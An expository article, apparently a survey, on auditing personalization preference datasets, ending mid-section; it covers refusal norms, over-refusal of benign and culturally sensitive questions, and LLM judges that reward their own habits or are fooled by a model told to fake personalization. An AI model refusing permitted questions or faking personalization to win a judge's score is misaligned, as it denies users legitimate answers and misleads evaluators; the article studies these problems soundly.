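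Personalization can change the tone. In another part of the study, the researchers gave 14 models a short profile of the user immediately before the user's message. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21 percentage points, with an average of 7. The users were synthetic and the messages were written to invite agreement, so these figures don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. But a personalized model may win comparisons by agreeing more, and an evaluator who doesn't measure agreement could mistake those wins for a better understanding of the user.

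A builder can collect data on a preference without deciding to satisfy it. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend steering models towards every preference that Community Alignment might reveal, and they say personalization needs bounds. Varying how far responses agree with the user would show which users want flattery, and the developer could still decline to provide it.

### Measuring style within pairs

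An auditor can measure length and format with a short script. For length, the ratio of the two responses' word counts is more useful than the difference, because 50 extra words matter more in a 50-word answer than in a 500-word one. The auditor should report the median ratio, the range of the middle half of the ratios, and the share of pairs whose lengths are within about 10% of each other. The lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the dataset also matter, since people's choices can't reveal their preferences outside that range.

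For format, the script can record whether each response has a list, headings or bold text. The auditor can then report how often only one response in a pair has each feature. People or a language model need to label tone, with a sample checked by hand. Automatic methods can find features that nobody thought to list.

For every feature, the auditor should report the share of pairs in which the two responses don't differ on that feature, alongside any average preference. This separates users who are indifferent from users who had no choice. The auditor should report PRISM's first turn separately, because the responses in later pairs come from a single model and are more alike. The auditor should also compare response lengths across models, because if one model writes most of the long answers, a preference for length will look the same as a preference for that model.

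The remaining step is to find out whether users differ consistently. Suppose each user has 20 pairs in which one response is clearly longer, and the auditor calculates how often each user picked the longer one. Even if everyone picked it with the same 50% probability, chance would make these rates vary between users, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

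or 11 percentage points. If the actual standard deviation is 20 points, the part that chance doesn't explain is $\sqrt{20^2 - 11^2}$, or about 17 points, which would be a large difference in taste. If it's close to 11, the data gives no sign that users differ, although with only 20 pairs each it could miss small differences. In a dataset like PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts, the auditor should repeat the calculation within topics, because someone who asks for recipes may pick longer answers than someone who asks for capital cities.

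## Checking what the responses refuse

A refusal norm is a rule, stated or implicit, about which requests a model declines and how. In many datasets, all users choose among responses that follow the same few refusal norms.

### What counts as declining

A model can decline a request, such as one for instructions on picking a lock. It can also discuss a subject without giving an opinion, as when someone asks whether abortion is wrong and gets only a list of arguments. Models also decline in different ways, some with a curt sentence and others with reasons and a safer suggestion. An audit should count these cases separately, because a user might want a model that turns down dangerous requests but says what it thinks about religion.

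Win rates also vary with the reason for refusing. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 responses from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) by hand and trained a classifier to sort the responses in almost 50,000 comparisons. He separates ethical refusals, which object to the request, from technical ones, which cite a lack of ability or information. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons and technical refusals 16%, while ordinary answers won 36%. The rest were losses or ties.

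People also care how a model declines. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial compliance, where the model gives some of what the user asked for. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation raised average satisfaction with occasional refusals from 1.23 to 1.91, though participants who encountered refusals still rated them below made-up answers.

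The way models refuse can also be a shared default. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examines 3,200 request-response pairs and finds that most models justify their refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame to the user. If all the models that generate a dataset's responses do this, a user who would prefer a refusal that doesn't blame them can't express that preference in the dataset.

### How one norm reaches every user

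Safety training shapes what the models that write the responses refuse. Developers disagree about what to refuse, even among harmless requests. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a user who wanted Rust code with "unsafe" types, a normal feature of the language. Larger models refused, while smaller versions answered. Choosing which models generate the responses therefore also means choosing a norm for refusals. That norm can change even when the model's name stays the same. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) tracked refusals on more than 400 social issues and found that outsiders can detect policy changes that companies never announced. An auditor should therefore record when the responses were written.

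Filters can remove the prompts that would have revealed a norm. The public version of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, leaves out content that a moderation system flagged. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses the unfiltered version because the flagged content supplied most of the cases where a model refused some requests and answered others like them.

A norm can also enter through the labels. A builder may instruct annotators to prefer safe answers, or write rules that rank a justified refusal above a harmful answer. Using a safety-trained language model as the judge can have a similar effect without any written rule. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had two language models judge the Chatbot Arena response pairs and compared their choices with those of the site's visitors.

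| Who chose | Win rate of ethical refusals | Effect of an ethical refusal | Effect of a technical refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 8% | −32 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | −12 points | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | −23 points | −29 points |

The judges declared far fewer ties than the visitors did, which raises all the judges' win rates, so the last two columns are more informative. They compare refusals with ordinary answers, adjusting for length, similarity to the prompt and the features of the opposing response. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals as much as people did, but it penalized ethical refusals much less. If it labels the data for a thousand simulated users, their preferences may all share that leniency towards ethical refusals.

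### When every candidate refuses

Suppose a model refuses a given prompt with probability $q$, and a builder samples two responses independently. The chance that exactly one of them refuses is

$$2q(1-q)$$

If a model refuses a prompt with probability $q$, the chance that exactly one of two independently sampled responses refuses is $2q(1-q)$. This is 50% when $q$ is 0.5, but only 9.5% when $q$ is 0.95, because both responses then refuse about 90% of the time. A user who sees two refusals can show that she prefers the polite one to the curt one, but not whether she would rather have had an answer or is glad the model refused.

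Sampling the same model again sometimes produces an answer instead of a refusal. Kireyev found hundreds of matched pairs in which one model refused a request and answered a nearly identical one, including exact duplicates whose outcomes differed only by chance. For these prompts, $q$ lies between 0 and 1. For others it is close to 1, and a builder who wants contrast needs a different model or different instructions.

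The average win rate of refusals also depends on what they are compared with. In Chatbot Arena, ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers, but 8% of their comparisons overall. The overall rate is higher because some were compared with another refusal or a disclaimer.

### What people chose in different datasets

Movva and colleagues measured how refusals affect people's choices in several datasets. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to find the main ways the two responses in a pair differ, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how each difference changes the win rate when the responses have equal word counts.

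| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Pairs that differ in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points | 16% |
| PRISM | Won't give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 points | 22–23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 points | 23% |
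| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Gives a definite answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 points | 12% |

The change is the difference between a response's win rate when it has the feature and its win rate when its opponent does. In Chatbot Arena, a gap of 31 points means that the refusing response wins about 35% of the time and the other about 65%, leaving out ties. The penalty for outright refusals is probably larger, because many of the pairs where the feature was active presumably contain only milder forms of reluctance. The feature was active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found explicit refusals in only 8.8%.

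The numbers for different datasets shouldn't be compared on one scale, because they concern different behaviour. PRISM's −14 is about opinions, while HH-RLHF's −14 is about violence and crime. HH-RLHF's annotators penalised both harmful answers and evasive ones. PRISM's participants disliked models that wouldn't give an opinion, but also disliked models that asserted one too firmly, and preferred a neutral tone. Sorting the datasets by whether their annotators liked refusals, or giving each a single refusal rate, would hide these distinctions.

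### Annotators, instructions or candidates?

PRISM and Community Alignment are the most useful datasets to compare because both gave people the same wording for starting conversations about values. In PRISM, responses to questions about abortion or religion often differ in whether the model engages with the question at all. In Community Alignment, none of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues could reliably describe concerns refusal. They suggest that the difference comes from how the candidate responses were generated, since PRISM sampled 21 models independently and Community Alignment asked one model for responses with diverse values. That seems likely, but Community Alignment's shared prompts also avoided politics. Their method also learns only 32 features per dataset, so it could miss rare refusals.

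The contrast between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF is harder to explain because the two datasets differ in almost every respect. Chatbot Arena's visitors bring their own requests. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) treats the decision to send a risky prompt as a preference in its own right, and someone who asks for violent fiction presumably wants to read it. Paid crowdworkers labeled HH-RLHF, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". To the extent that their instructions defined harmless answers as better, their labels reflect Anthropic's norm as well as their own.

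How harshly users judge refusals depends partly on the prompt, even on a single website. Pasch found that Chatbot Arena visitors judged refusals less harshly when the request was clearly sensitive, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they had asked. Two datasets whose users had identical tastes could therefore show different penalties for refusals because one contains more requests that are clearly sensitive.

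Kireyev's results also suggest that the setting matters. He compared conversations with near-identical opening messages, some of which the model refused, and checked whether the user wrote again. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and conversation sample that he could measure precisely, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4o, the drop was among the largest in ordinary traffic but only 2.9 points in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. Leaving a conversation isn't the same as preferring another response, but this variation is a reason not to treat any dataset's refusal penalty as a fixed fact about people.

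To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to show both groups of annotators the same pairs under both sets of instructions, then sort the remaining disagreements by cause. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes misapplied tasks, ambiguous policies, and differences in values. Of these, only differences in values are a reason to personalize.

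All of these effects are averages, so they can't show whether individual users differ. Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice but seems to offer few choices between an answer and a refusal. PRISM also identifies users, and it includes comparisons where one response gives an opinion and the other declines. But if those make up a fifth of a typical participant's 19 comparisons, she has made only about four relevant choices. An analyst could pool these choices across participants to estimate how much people vary, but four are too few to show what one participant wants.

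### Safety training and cultural knowledge

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tested whether models refuse equally often across topics and countries. They asked 26 models 864 questions from two opinion surveys covering 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on topics such as LGBTQ+ acceptance, domestic violence and religious tolerance, and 47 as benign, such as how important family is.

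Fully post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. In OLMo-32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three stages of post-training. Model size didn't predict the extra refusals, so two datasets with similar-sized generators can have quite different refusal norms. Models also refused more sensitive questions when told to imagine being a person from the country (24.1%) than when asked how an average person there would respond (17.6%). Simulating users by giving a model a persona could therefore add refusals that the real people would not make.

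The researchers also examined what the models would have answered. At the moment of refusal, they took the model's probabilities for the next token, kept only those of the valid survey answers, rescaled them to add up to 1, and calculated the average answer $\hat{y}$. They scored it against the country's average survey response $y$:

$$1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

On sensitive questions, the suppressed answers scored 0.718 and the freely given ones scored 0.690. Zahraei and colleagues call this the "alignment veto", meaning that the model has information about a country's views but safety training stops it from stating them.

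The difference of 0.028 is small, and the two scores come from different sets of questions. Models most often refused questions about LGBTQ+ acceptance, though they were fairly accurate when they did answer them. They readily answered questions about gender equality, but inaccurately. The mix of topics could therefore explain part of the difference. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the gap in average scores disappeared. Better evidence for the veto comes from experiments that switched off the refusal behaviour inside a model, which then gave the answer it had encoded.

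The study's check on refusal detection is useful for any audit. A small language model had labelled the responses, and three people reviewed 500 that it had labelled as refusals. In 136 (27.2%), the majority of reviewers found a substantive answer. Some responses included a disclaimer about having no data, followed by an estimate. Correcting such errors across the whole study reduced the gap between sensitive and benign questions, averaged over all 26 models, only from 7.3 to 6.2 points. But for one Arabic model, FANAR-1.9B, the gap fell from 20.5 to 1.9 points. An automatic detector may therefore be good enough for an average over many models but badly wrong about one generator in a particular dataset.

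The study shows that a norm applied to everyone can have unequal effects. Models refused questions about Palestine most often, at 35.2%, even though their answers were most accurate for that country. The study doesn't show which responses people there would choose. The pattern isn't inevitable, since GPT-5 had almost no extra refusals on sensitive questions and the highest accuracy on them.

### An audit of safety labels

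Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, wrote a refusal norm down in full. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, first records a few facts about each prompt, such as its topic and whether it asks for step-by-step instructions, and about each response, such as whether it refuses. Eight rules turn these facts into a verdict, and a fixed ranking orders the verdicts from best to worst:

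1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The verdict is $R(p(x), r(x,y))$, where $p(x)$ stands for the facts about the prompt and $r(x,y)$ for those about the response. The formula has no user term $u$, so the norm is the same for everyone, by design. Writing it this way lets a reader trace any label to a particular fact, rule or ranking, and also find gaps. For example, a plain question about a sensitive topic, with no request for a method and no stated educational, historical or fictional purpose, usually falls under no rule, so the pair gets no label.

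The written rules didn't make the labels stable. Originally, the model assessed each prompt twice, once with each response, and in 291 of 481 pairs the two descriptions of the prompt differed. When Lyu and Rahmani had it assess each prompt once, on its own, 65 of the 465 resulting labels (14%) reversed. When the same model instead judged the responses directly, using a short description of each rule, it reversed 93 of 443 labels (21%).

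These differences affected the models trained on the labels. The researchers trained Gemma-4-12B on the same 443 pairs with each set of labels, then tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The model refused 40.5% of them after training on the rule-based labels and 45.6% after training on the judge's. It refused about 85% of toxic prompts both times. This shows that a labelling method can change how often a model refuses harmless requests, even when the candidate responses are identical. The lower rate doesn't prove that the rule-based labels are better, because the refusal detector only matched certain phrases and didn't check whether the answers were helpful.

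The labelling model also refused some prompts itself, which left gaps in the labels. When Lyu and Rahmani tested it on 200 human-annotated prompts, it answered eight with refusals or messages of support instead of the requested facts. All eight were among the 22 prompts marked as harmful and about self-harm. If a builder drops such failures, the dataset loses some of the cases where the refusal norm matters most.

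### Should everyone get the same refusals?

The main argument for a common norm is that responses can harm people other than the user. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may sincerely prefer the model that provides them, but that preference does not protect potential victims. Movva and colleagues show that people's preferences can conflict with safety. A reward model trained on Chatbot Arena's choices was right on only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed up to 1,000 choices in which people had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, accuracy rose to 46.2% with no loss elsewhere. They personalized only low-risk features, such as the use of lists.

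Opponents of a single norm reply that many refusals have little to do with protecting anyone. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes safety judgements as subjective and dependent on culture, and objects to treating disagreement between annotators as noise. Some of the Chatbot Arena choices that Movva and colleagues list as unsafe support this view. One is for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. Reversing that choice doesn't obviously protect anyone, and a safety benchmark that rewards the reversal is also applying a norm.

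The two sides could agree on many cases by asking whom an answer could harm. Instructions for hurting people belong under a common rule, while whether a chatbot should share its view of a film can depend on the user. Conversations about self-harm are harder because the person at risk is the user, whose stated preference may be a poor guide to her interests. Questions of culture are also harder because the answers can affect other people, such as gay people or victims of domestic violence. On these questions, a model can report what most people in a country believe without endorsing it.

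Dataset builders also have a practical reason to leave some preferences unmeasured. To find out who would choose a dangerous answer over a refusal, they have to generate dangerous answers and show them to people. This is a good reason to hold refusals constant for questions about weapons, but a much weaker one for questions about religion or dark humour.

### Reporting the norm

An auditor can describe a norm without deciding whether it is right. The auditor first sorts the responses into those that answer, answer in part, decline the request, decline to give an opinion, or cite a technical limit. If this is done automatically, people need to check the labels by hand. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that one of its judges marked 58% of responses as non-responsive, including long technical answers. Reviewers should read a sample of apparent answers as well as apparent refusals. Zahraei and colleagues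 checked only apparent refusals, so they couldn't tell how many refusals their detector had missed.

The auditor then counts how often the candidates differ. This table uses invented numbers for a dataset with two responses per prompt:

| Type of prompt | Both decline | One declines | Neither declines | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could harm other people | 90% | 8% | 2% | 94% |
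| Asks for an opinion | 70% | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| Violent or sexual fiction | 45% | 10% | 45% | 50% |

Fiction has the most moderate refusal rate, but only a tenth of its pairs offer a choice between an answer and a refusal. Opinion questions have a much higher refusal rate and twice as many such pairs. The auditor should repeat the count for each language, and for each country if the prompts mention one, because an average could hide differences like those that Zahraei and colleagues found.

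Each row also needs a source and a reason. An entry might read "declines to give opinions on abortion; from the generating models' training; no reason stated", or "refuses to explain how to make weapons; builder's rule; to protect others". With these entries, readers who want one norm for everyone can check that the dataset applies it consistently, and those who want more variation can see which pairs to collect. If they still disagree about the rule itself, better records won't resolve it, because, as Lyu and Rahmani write, "Reproducing the computation alone cannot decide that dispute."

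## Checking the judge that stands in for every user

A judge can determine more than refusals for every user. In datasets with simulated users, a language model or reward model also judges ordinary matters of taste, and any bias it has regardless of the user becomes part of everyone's preferences.

### One judge with two jobs

A judge may label the training data by picking the winning response in each pair, score the personalized model after training, or do both. An auditor should record who does each job, because labeling mistakes and scoring mistakes have different effects. If a judge labels and people score, low ratings from people can expose bad labels. If people label and a judge scores, the model may be good even though its score is misleading. If the same judge does both, it gives high scores to the habits the model learned from its labels, so the results look fine even if the labels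 are bad.

Suppose the judge's score for a response is

$$J(x,y,u) = r(x,y,u) + b(x,y)$$

where $r$ is how much user $u$ would really like the response and $b$ is the judge's own bias, which is the same for every user. Training on this judge's labels teaches a model to raise both. If it raises $r$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.5, the same judge reports an improvement of 0.7, but the user notices only 0.2. A second judge with an unrelated bias would also report about 0.2 on average. If the second judge shares half of the first one's bias, it would report 0.45.

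Using one judge to create the preference data and grade the models can still be a sound control, as in the value-learning experiment on PRISM's prompts. Castricato and colleagues used GPT-4 for both jobs in PERSONA for a similar reason. They wanted to grade models by the same preferences that had generated the data, so that other researchers could reproduce the results.

They also compared GPT-4 with people by asking 80 participants to imitate one of 20 personas each while choosing between answers to ten questions. Agreement between GPT-4 and the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, which is high. GPT-4 therefore seems to interpret a persona much as people do. But the participants were also guessing from a description, so the test can't show how someone who fits the description would choose.

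### What PersonalLLM's users can't disagree about

Each simulated user in PersonalLLM is a weighted mix of ten reward models, so none can like formal prose more than all ten models do. The same limit applies to every other feature of a response. User $i$ scores a response as

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{ib}\,RM_b(x,y), \qquad w_{ib} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_b w_{ib} = 1$$

For two responses A and B, reward model $b$'s preference for A is $d_b = RM_b(x,A) - RM_b(x,B)$, and user $i$'s preference for A is $\sum_b w_{ib}\,d_b$.

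If all ten reward models score A higher, every $d_b$ is positive. No weight is negative and at least one is above zero, so the sum is positive and the user prefers A too. Because the weights add up to 1, the sum is a weighted average of the $d_b$ and lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

For example, suppose three reward models have differences of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. A user with equal weights prefers A by 0.27. A user who puts 80% of her weight on the third model and 10% on each of the others prefers A by 0.15. Whatever the weights, the difference stays between 0.1 and 0.5, so a million simulated users would all choose A.

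If the third difference were −0.1 instead, some users would choose B. For example, a user who splits her weight between the first and third models would choose B if she gave the third more than two-thirds of the weight. Simulated users can therefore disagree about a pair only if the reward models disagree about it.

Any preference that all ten reward models share is thus a default for every user. Six of the ten come from two developers, so some of their agreement may reflect similar training data. Each prompt has eight responses, which make 28 pairs. To measure how far the default extends, an auditor can use the recorded scores to count the pairs on which all ten models prefer the same response. A method's high score on those pairs is no evidence that it has learned anything about a particular user.

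One of the ten models needs a separate check, because its name, "beaver-7b-v1.0-cost", identifies it as a cost model. Such models usually give higher scores to more harmful responses, so their scores need a sign change before they can serve as rewards. Zollo and colleagues don't describe a sign change. If the code doesn't make one either, simulated users with a large weight on this model would tend to prefer harmful answers, and this mistake would add spurious disagreement to the dataset.

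### How different the users really are

Zollo and colleagues draw each user's weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares that add up to 1. A parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. For ten reward models, the expected sum of a user's squared weights is

$$\frac{\alpha + 1}{10\alpha + 1}$$

A user's largest weight is always at least as big as this sum. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the value Zollo and colleagues use in their main experiments, a user therefore puts at least 70% of her weight on a single reward model on average. This makes the 1,000 users closer to ten types with individual variations than to 1,000 independent tastes. At $\alpha = 0.01$ the figure is 92%, and Zollo and colleagues note that users then cluster very tightly around the ten models. Larger values of $\alpha$ make users more alike, because everyone's weights move towards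 the same average.

The scale of the scores also matters, because two responses may typically differ by 5 points under one reward model and by 0.5 under another. Zollo and colleagues' formula mixes the scores as they are, and they don't mention rescaling them first. Suppose a user gives 20% of her weight to the first model and 80% to the second. In a typical disagreement, the first contributes $0.2 \times 5 = 1$ and the second only $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, so her preference follows the model with the smaller weight.

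Without rescaling, the models with the widest range of scores would determine more of the users' choices than their weights suggest, and the population would be less varied than it looks. An auditor should check the code for a rescaling step. If there isn't one, the auditor can divide each model's scores by their standard deviation, recompute the users' choices and count how many change. The unanimity result holds either way, because dividing by a positive number doesn't change which response a model scores higher.

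### The comparison with persona prompting

Zollo and colleagues compared their users with a persona-prompting baseline. They gave one of the ten reward models 500 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of descriptions of people, and had it score the responses for each persona. Every user then voted for one of the eight responses to each prompt.

| Measure | PersonalLLM's users | Persona prompting |
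|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response wins a majority | About half | Nearly 90% |
| Prompts on which at least five responses get a vote | Roughly 60% | Roughly 30% |
| Models whose responses win | Spread fairly widely | Mostly four of the eight |

Persona prompting produced much less disagreement on every measure. Adding a description of a person seems to have changed the reward model's choices only slightly, so the 500 personas mostly made the same choices. A model trained to follow instructions might have responded more strongly to the personas. The second measure also favours PersonalLLM a little, because an unpopular response is more likely to get at least one vote from 1,000 users than from 500.

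Simulated users who disagree more aren't necessarily more realistic. If they voted at random, each response would get about an eighth of the votes and none would win a majority. Some evidence suggests that PersonalLLM's users don't disagree at random. They disagreed more about prompts with words such as "imagine", "opinion" and "poem" than about prompts that begin with "who", "when" or "where", as one would expect of people. But this doesn't show that they disagree about the same responses as people would, or to the same extent.

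### Matching survey answers

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with real people on OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice survey questions that large samples of Americans have answered. For each question, they measured the gap between the simulated users' answers and the public's using the Wasserstein distance $W$, which reflects how many votes would have to move, and how far, to make the two distributions match. The score is $1 - W$, so 1 is a perfect match. PersonalLLM's users scored 0.839 for the US population as a whole, higher than any language model in the original OpinionQA study. They also scored highest for 59 of 60 demographic groups.

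The score is hard to interpret because a population with no opinions can also do well. In an invented example, a question has four ordered answers, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, which the public chooses 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. Users who pick at random choose each answer 25% of the time and score 0.83. If every user picks the most popular answer, the score is 0.67. The score therefore penalizes unanimous agreement but can be high just because answers are spread out. The published comparison has no random baseline to show how much of the 0.839 comes from spread alone.

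The test also doesn't show that any simulated user resembles a person, because it compares the distribution of answers one question at a time. If half the public supports one policy and half supports another, the score is the same whether the same people support both or different people support each. A personalization method has to learn how one person's answers relate to each other, since it uses a user's earlier choices to predict later ones.

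The demographic results have a similar limit. Zollo and colleagues compared the same simulated population with every group, and it scored 0.817 for conservatives and 0.833 for liberals. Both groups' answers are therefore fairly close to the population's, but that doesn't mean the dataset contains conservative and liberal users. Choosing a survey answer is also a different task from choosing between two long chatbot responses.

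### When a simulation doesn't have to be realistic

Zollo and colleagues defend their unrealistic users by comparing them to ImageNet's artificial tasks, which still led to better methods. They also point to research on recommender systems, where developers routinely compare methods on simulated users because they can't ask real ones to rate every version.

The defence is reasonable for questions about learning, such as how many examples a method needs or whether it can use information from similar users. It is weaker when a method can score well without learning about the user, and one of PersonalLLM's own experiments shows how this can happen. Zollo and colleagues gave a small Llama model examples of responses and asked it to answer a new prompt in a way the user would like. In one condition, they labelled the responses the user liked least as the ones she liked. The model still did better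 than with no examples.

They explain that all eight models that wrote the examples were stronger than the small Llama model, so even a user's least favourite response was a good example to imitate. The mislabelled examples taught the model to write better answers for everyone, and the simulated users rewarded those answers. Accurate examples worked better still, so some personalization took place. The gain over mislabelled examples is better evidence of personalization than the gain over no examples, but it still includes some general quality, because responses a user likes are also likely to be better in general.

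### Where judges and people part ways

Comparisons with human ratings show how misleading a judge can be. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected facts about users, such as their interests and jobs, from real chatbot conversations. Three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then wrote responses using those facts, and generic ones for comparison. Without knowing which was which, the annotators and the same five models rated each pair from 1 (strongly prefer the generic response) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized one).

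The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized responses to be no better than the generic ones. The judges were all more enthusiastic.

| Who rated | Average rating | Correlation with people's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

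The two columns measure different problems. Llama was by far the most generous judge, but its ratings also correlated most strongly with people's. If it overrated all personalized responses equally, it could still help compare two personalized models, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether to personalize at all.

The low correlations partly reflect disagreement among the annotators, whose ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. If a fourth annotator agreed with each of the other three to the same degree, her ratings would correlate with their average at about

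$$\frac{0.325}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.325)/3}} \approx 0.44$$

The best judges, at 0.36 to 0.38, are therefore not much worse than another human annotator would be. But the annotators were all judging on behalf of someone else, so the study can't show how satisfied the users themselves would have been.

Some of the judges' high ratings went to responses that mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning". Several of the openly available models rated these responses higher, while for people the difference was only 0.03 points. Claude erred in the other direction, rating them 0.39 points lower. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own responses also tended to reward them most as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This correlation is based on only five models, but it is what one would expect if a model judges responses by its own habits.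 It's also a reason to be wary of datasets like PERSONA, in which one model both writes and judges.

Using several judges may not solve the problem, because a panel can look reliable when its members share the same default. In the earlier step, the same five models labeled which facts were relevant to each prompt. They agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.60) than the annotators did (0.43), but agreement between models and annotators was only 0.30. The annotators marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. A smaller model, for instance, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a factual question about music theory.

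### Users who judge for themselves

Few personalization studies involve the actual users. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 personalization papers from a major 2025 language-technology conference. Seventeen used language models as judges, and only two included studies with real end users.

One team built a research assistant that infers a profile from papers a researcher selects, suggests ways to tailor the answer, and then writes a report. It performed well in tests with simulated users and a language model as the judge. The team then interviewed 21 computer science researchers who had used the assistant for their own questions. The researchers were satisfied with 73% of the profiles, suggestions and tailored passages. Their complaints about the rest included nine common problems that the automatic measures had missed. Some profiles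 applied a claim true of one paper to all of a person's work, many suggestions were too narrow, and reports were often too vague.

Balepur and colleagues checked whether judges could have predicted these complaints. They matched each output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one chosen at random and one for its similar style. The judges were four language models, each given the same material as the user, along with a definition of the problem and six examples. Always guessing "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time, and none of the judges did significantly better. Removing the examples or the definitions didn't help.

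This doesn't mean that the judges knew nothing. Suppose a judge correctly flags 60% of the disliked outputs and wrongly flags 30% of the liked ones. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.6 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.7 = 0.667$$

which is the same as always guessing "liked", even though its warnings contain useful information. The choice of liked outputs with a similar style also made the task harder than usual. Still, a judge that performs like this couldn't replace the users, because half of its warnings would be false alarms and it would miss 40% of the disliked outputs.

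The study's results also favour personalization more than the annotators' ratings did. In a preliminary round, all five participants preferred the tailored reports to generic ones. Five people is a very small sample, but they were judging on their own behalf and could correct their profiles first.

### Showing the judge a person's own choices

A judge might do better with examples of a person's choices than with a description of that person. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, choosing one or calling them equal. The annotators also watched replays of their work and explained their decisions aloud. The judge then received up to eight of a person's past choices, with or without the explanations, and predicted new ones.

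In the recommended setup, with eight choices and their explanations, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% for judgements of harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% for helpfulness. Averaged over all setups, the gains were only 2.8 and 1.4 points. The judge did 3 to 4 points worse with examples from other annotators, so some of the information was clearly personal. But on average the judge didn't significantly beat always guessing the person's most frequent answer.

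Personalization matters most when an annotator disagrees with the majority, and these cases were also the hardest for the judge. It matched the annotator's answer about 36–37% of the time, compared with 33% for picking one of the three answers at random and 0% for always predicting the majority's answer. He and colleagues also found that annotators who often disagreed with the majority were harder to simulate. Even a judge with access to a person's own choices may therefore represent unusual users worst.

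### Cancelling the judge's bias

Another solution is to design the test so that the judge's bias can't help a model that ignores the user. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) do this in *APM* with random preferences. To show why a general question about personalization isn't enough, they first told a Qwen model to write as if it knew the user well, gave it no information about the user, and had another model grade the results.

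| Response | Overall quality | Personalization, judge has no user information | Personalization, judge has a list of traits | Score with random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 5.52 |
| Large model, told to fake it | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 5.42 |
| Small model, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 5.40 |

Faking personalization lowered the quality score but raised the personalization score, even when the judge had a list of the user's traits. The large model also scored higher than the small one on personalization, although neither knew anything about the user. In the last column, the judge instead rated ten aspects of style from 1 to 10, and each rating had a 50% chance of being reversed. All three responses scored close to the midpoint of 5.5.

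The benchmark uses the same principle. Each user has traits that show in how she writes, such as being enthusiastic or anxious. Her trait vector $a_u$ has an entry of 1 for a trait she shows, −1 for its opposite and 0 for a trait that plays no role. A hidden matrix $C$ turns these traits into preferences for styles of response, such as persuasive or casual:

$$p_{u,j} = \sum_i C_{ji}\,a_{u,i}$$

If $p_{u,j}$ is positive, user $u$ likes style $j$, and if it's negative, she dislikes it. The judge rates how strongly a response $y$ shows each style, $J_j(y)$, and the reward is

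$$r = \sum_j p_{u,j}\,J_j(y)$$

Each run uses its own randomly drawn $C$. Enthusiastic users might like persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next, so a model can't rely on stereotypes. It has to learn from feedback what enthusiastic users want in the current run, and recognize those users from their earlier messages.

### Why the expected reward is zero

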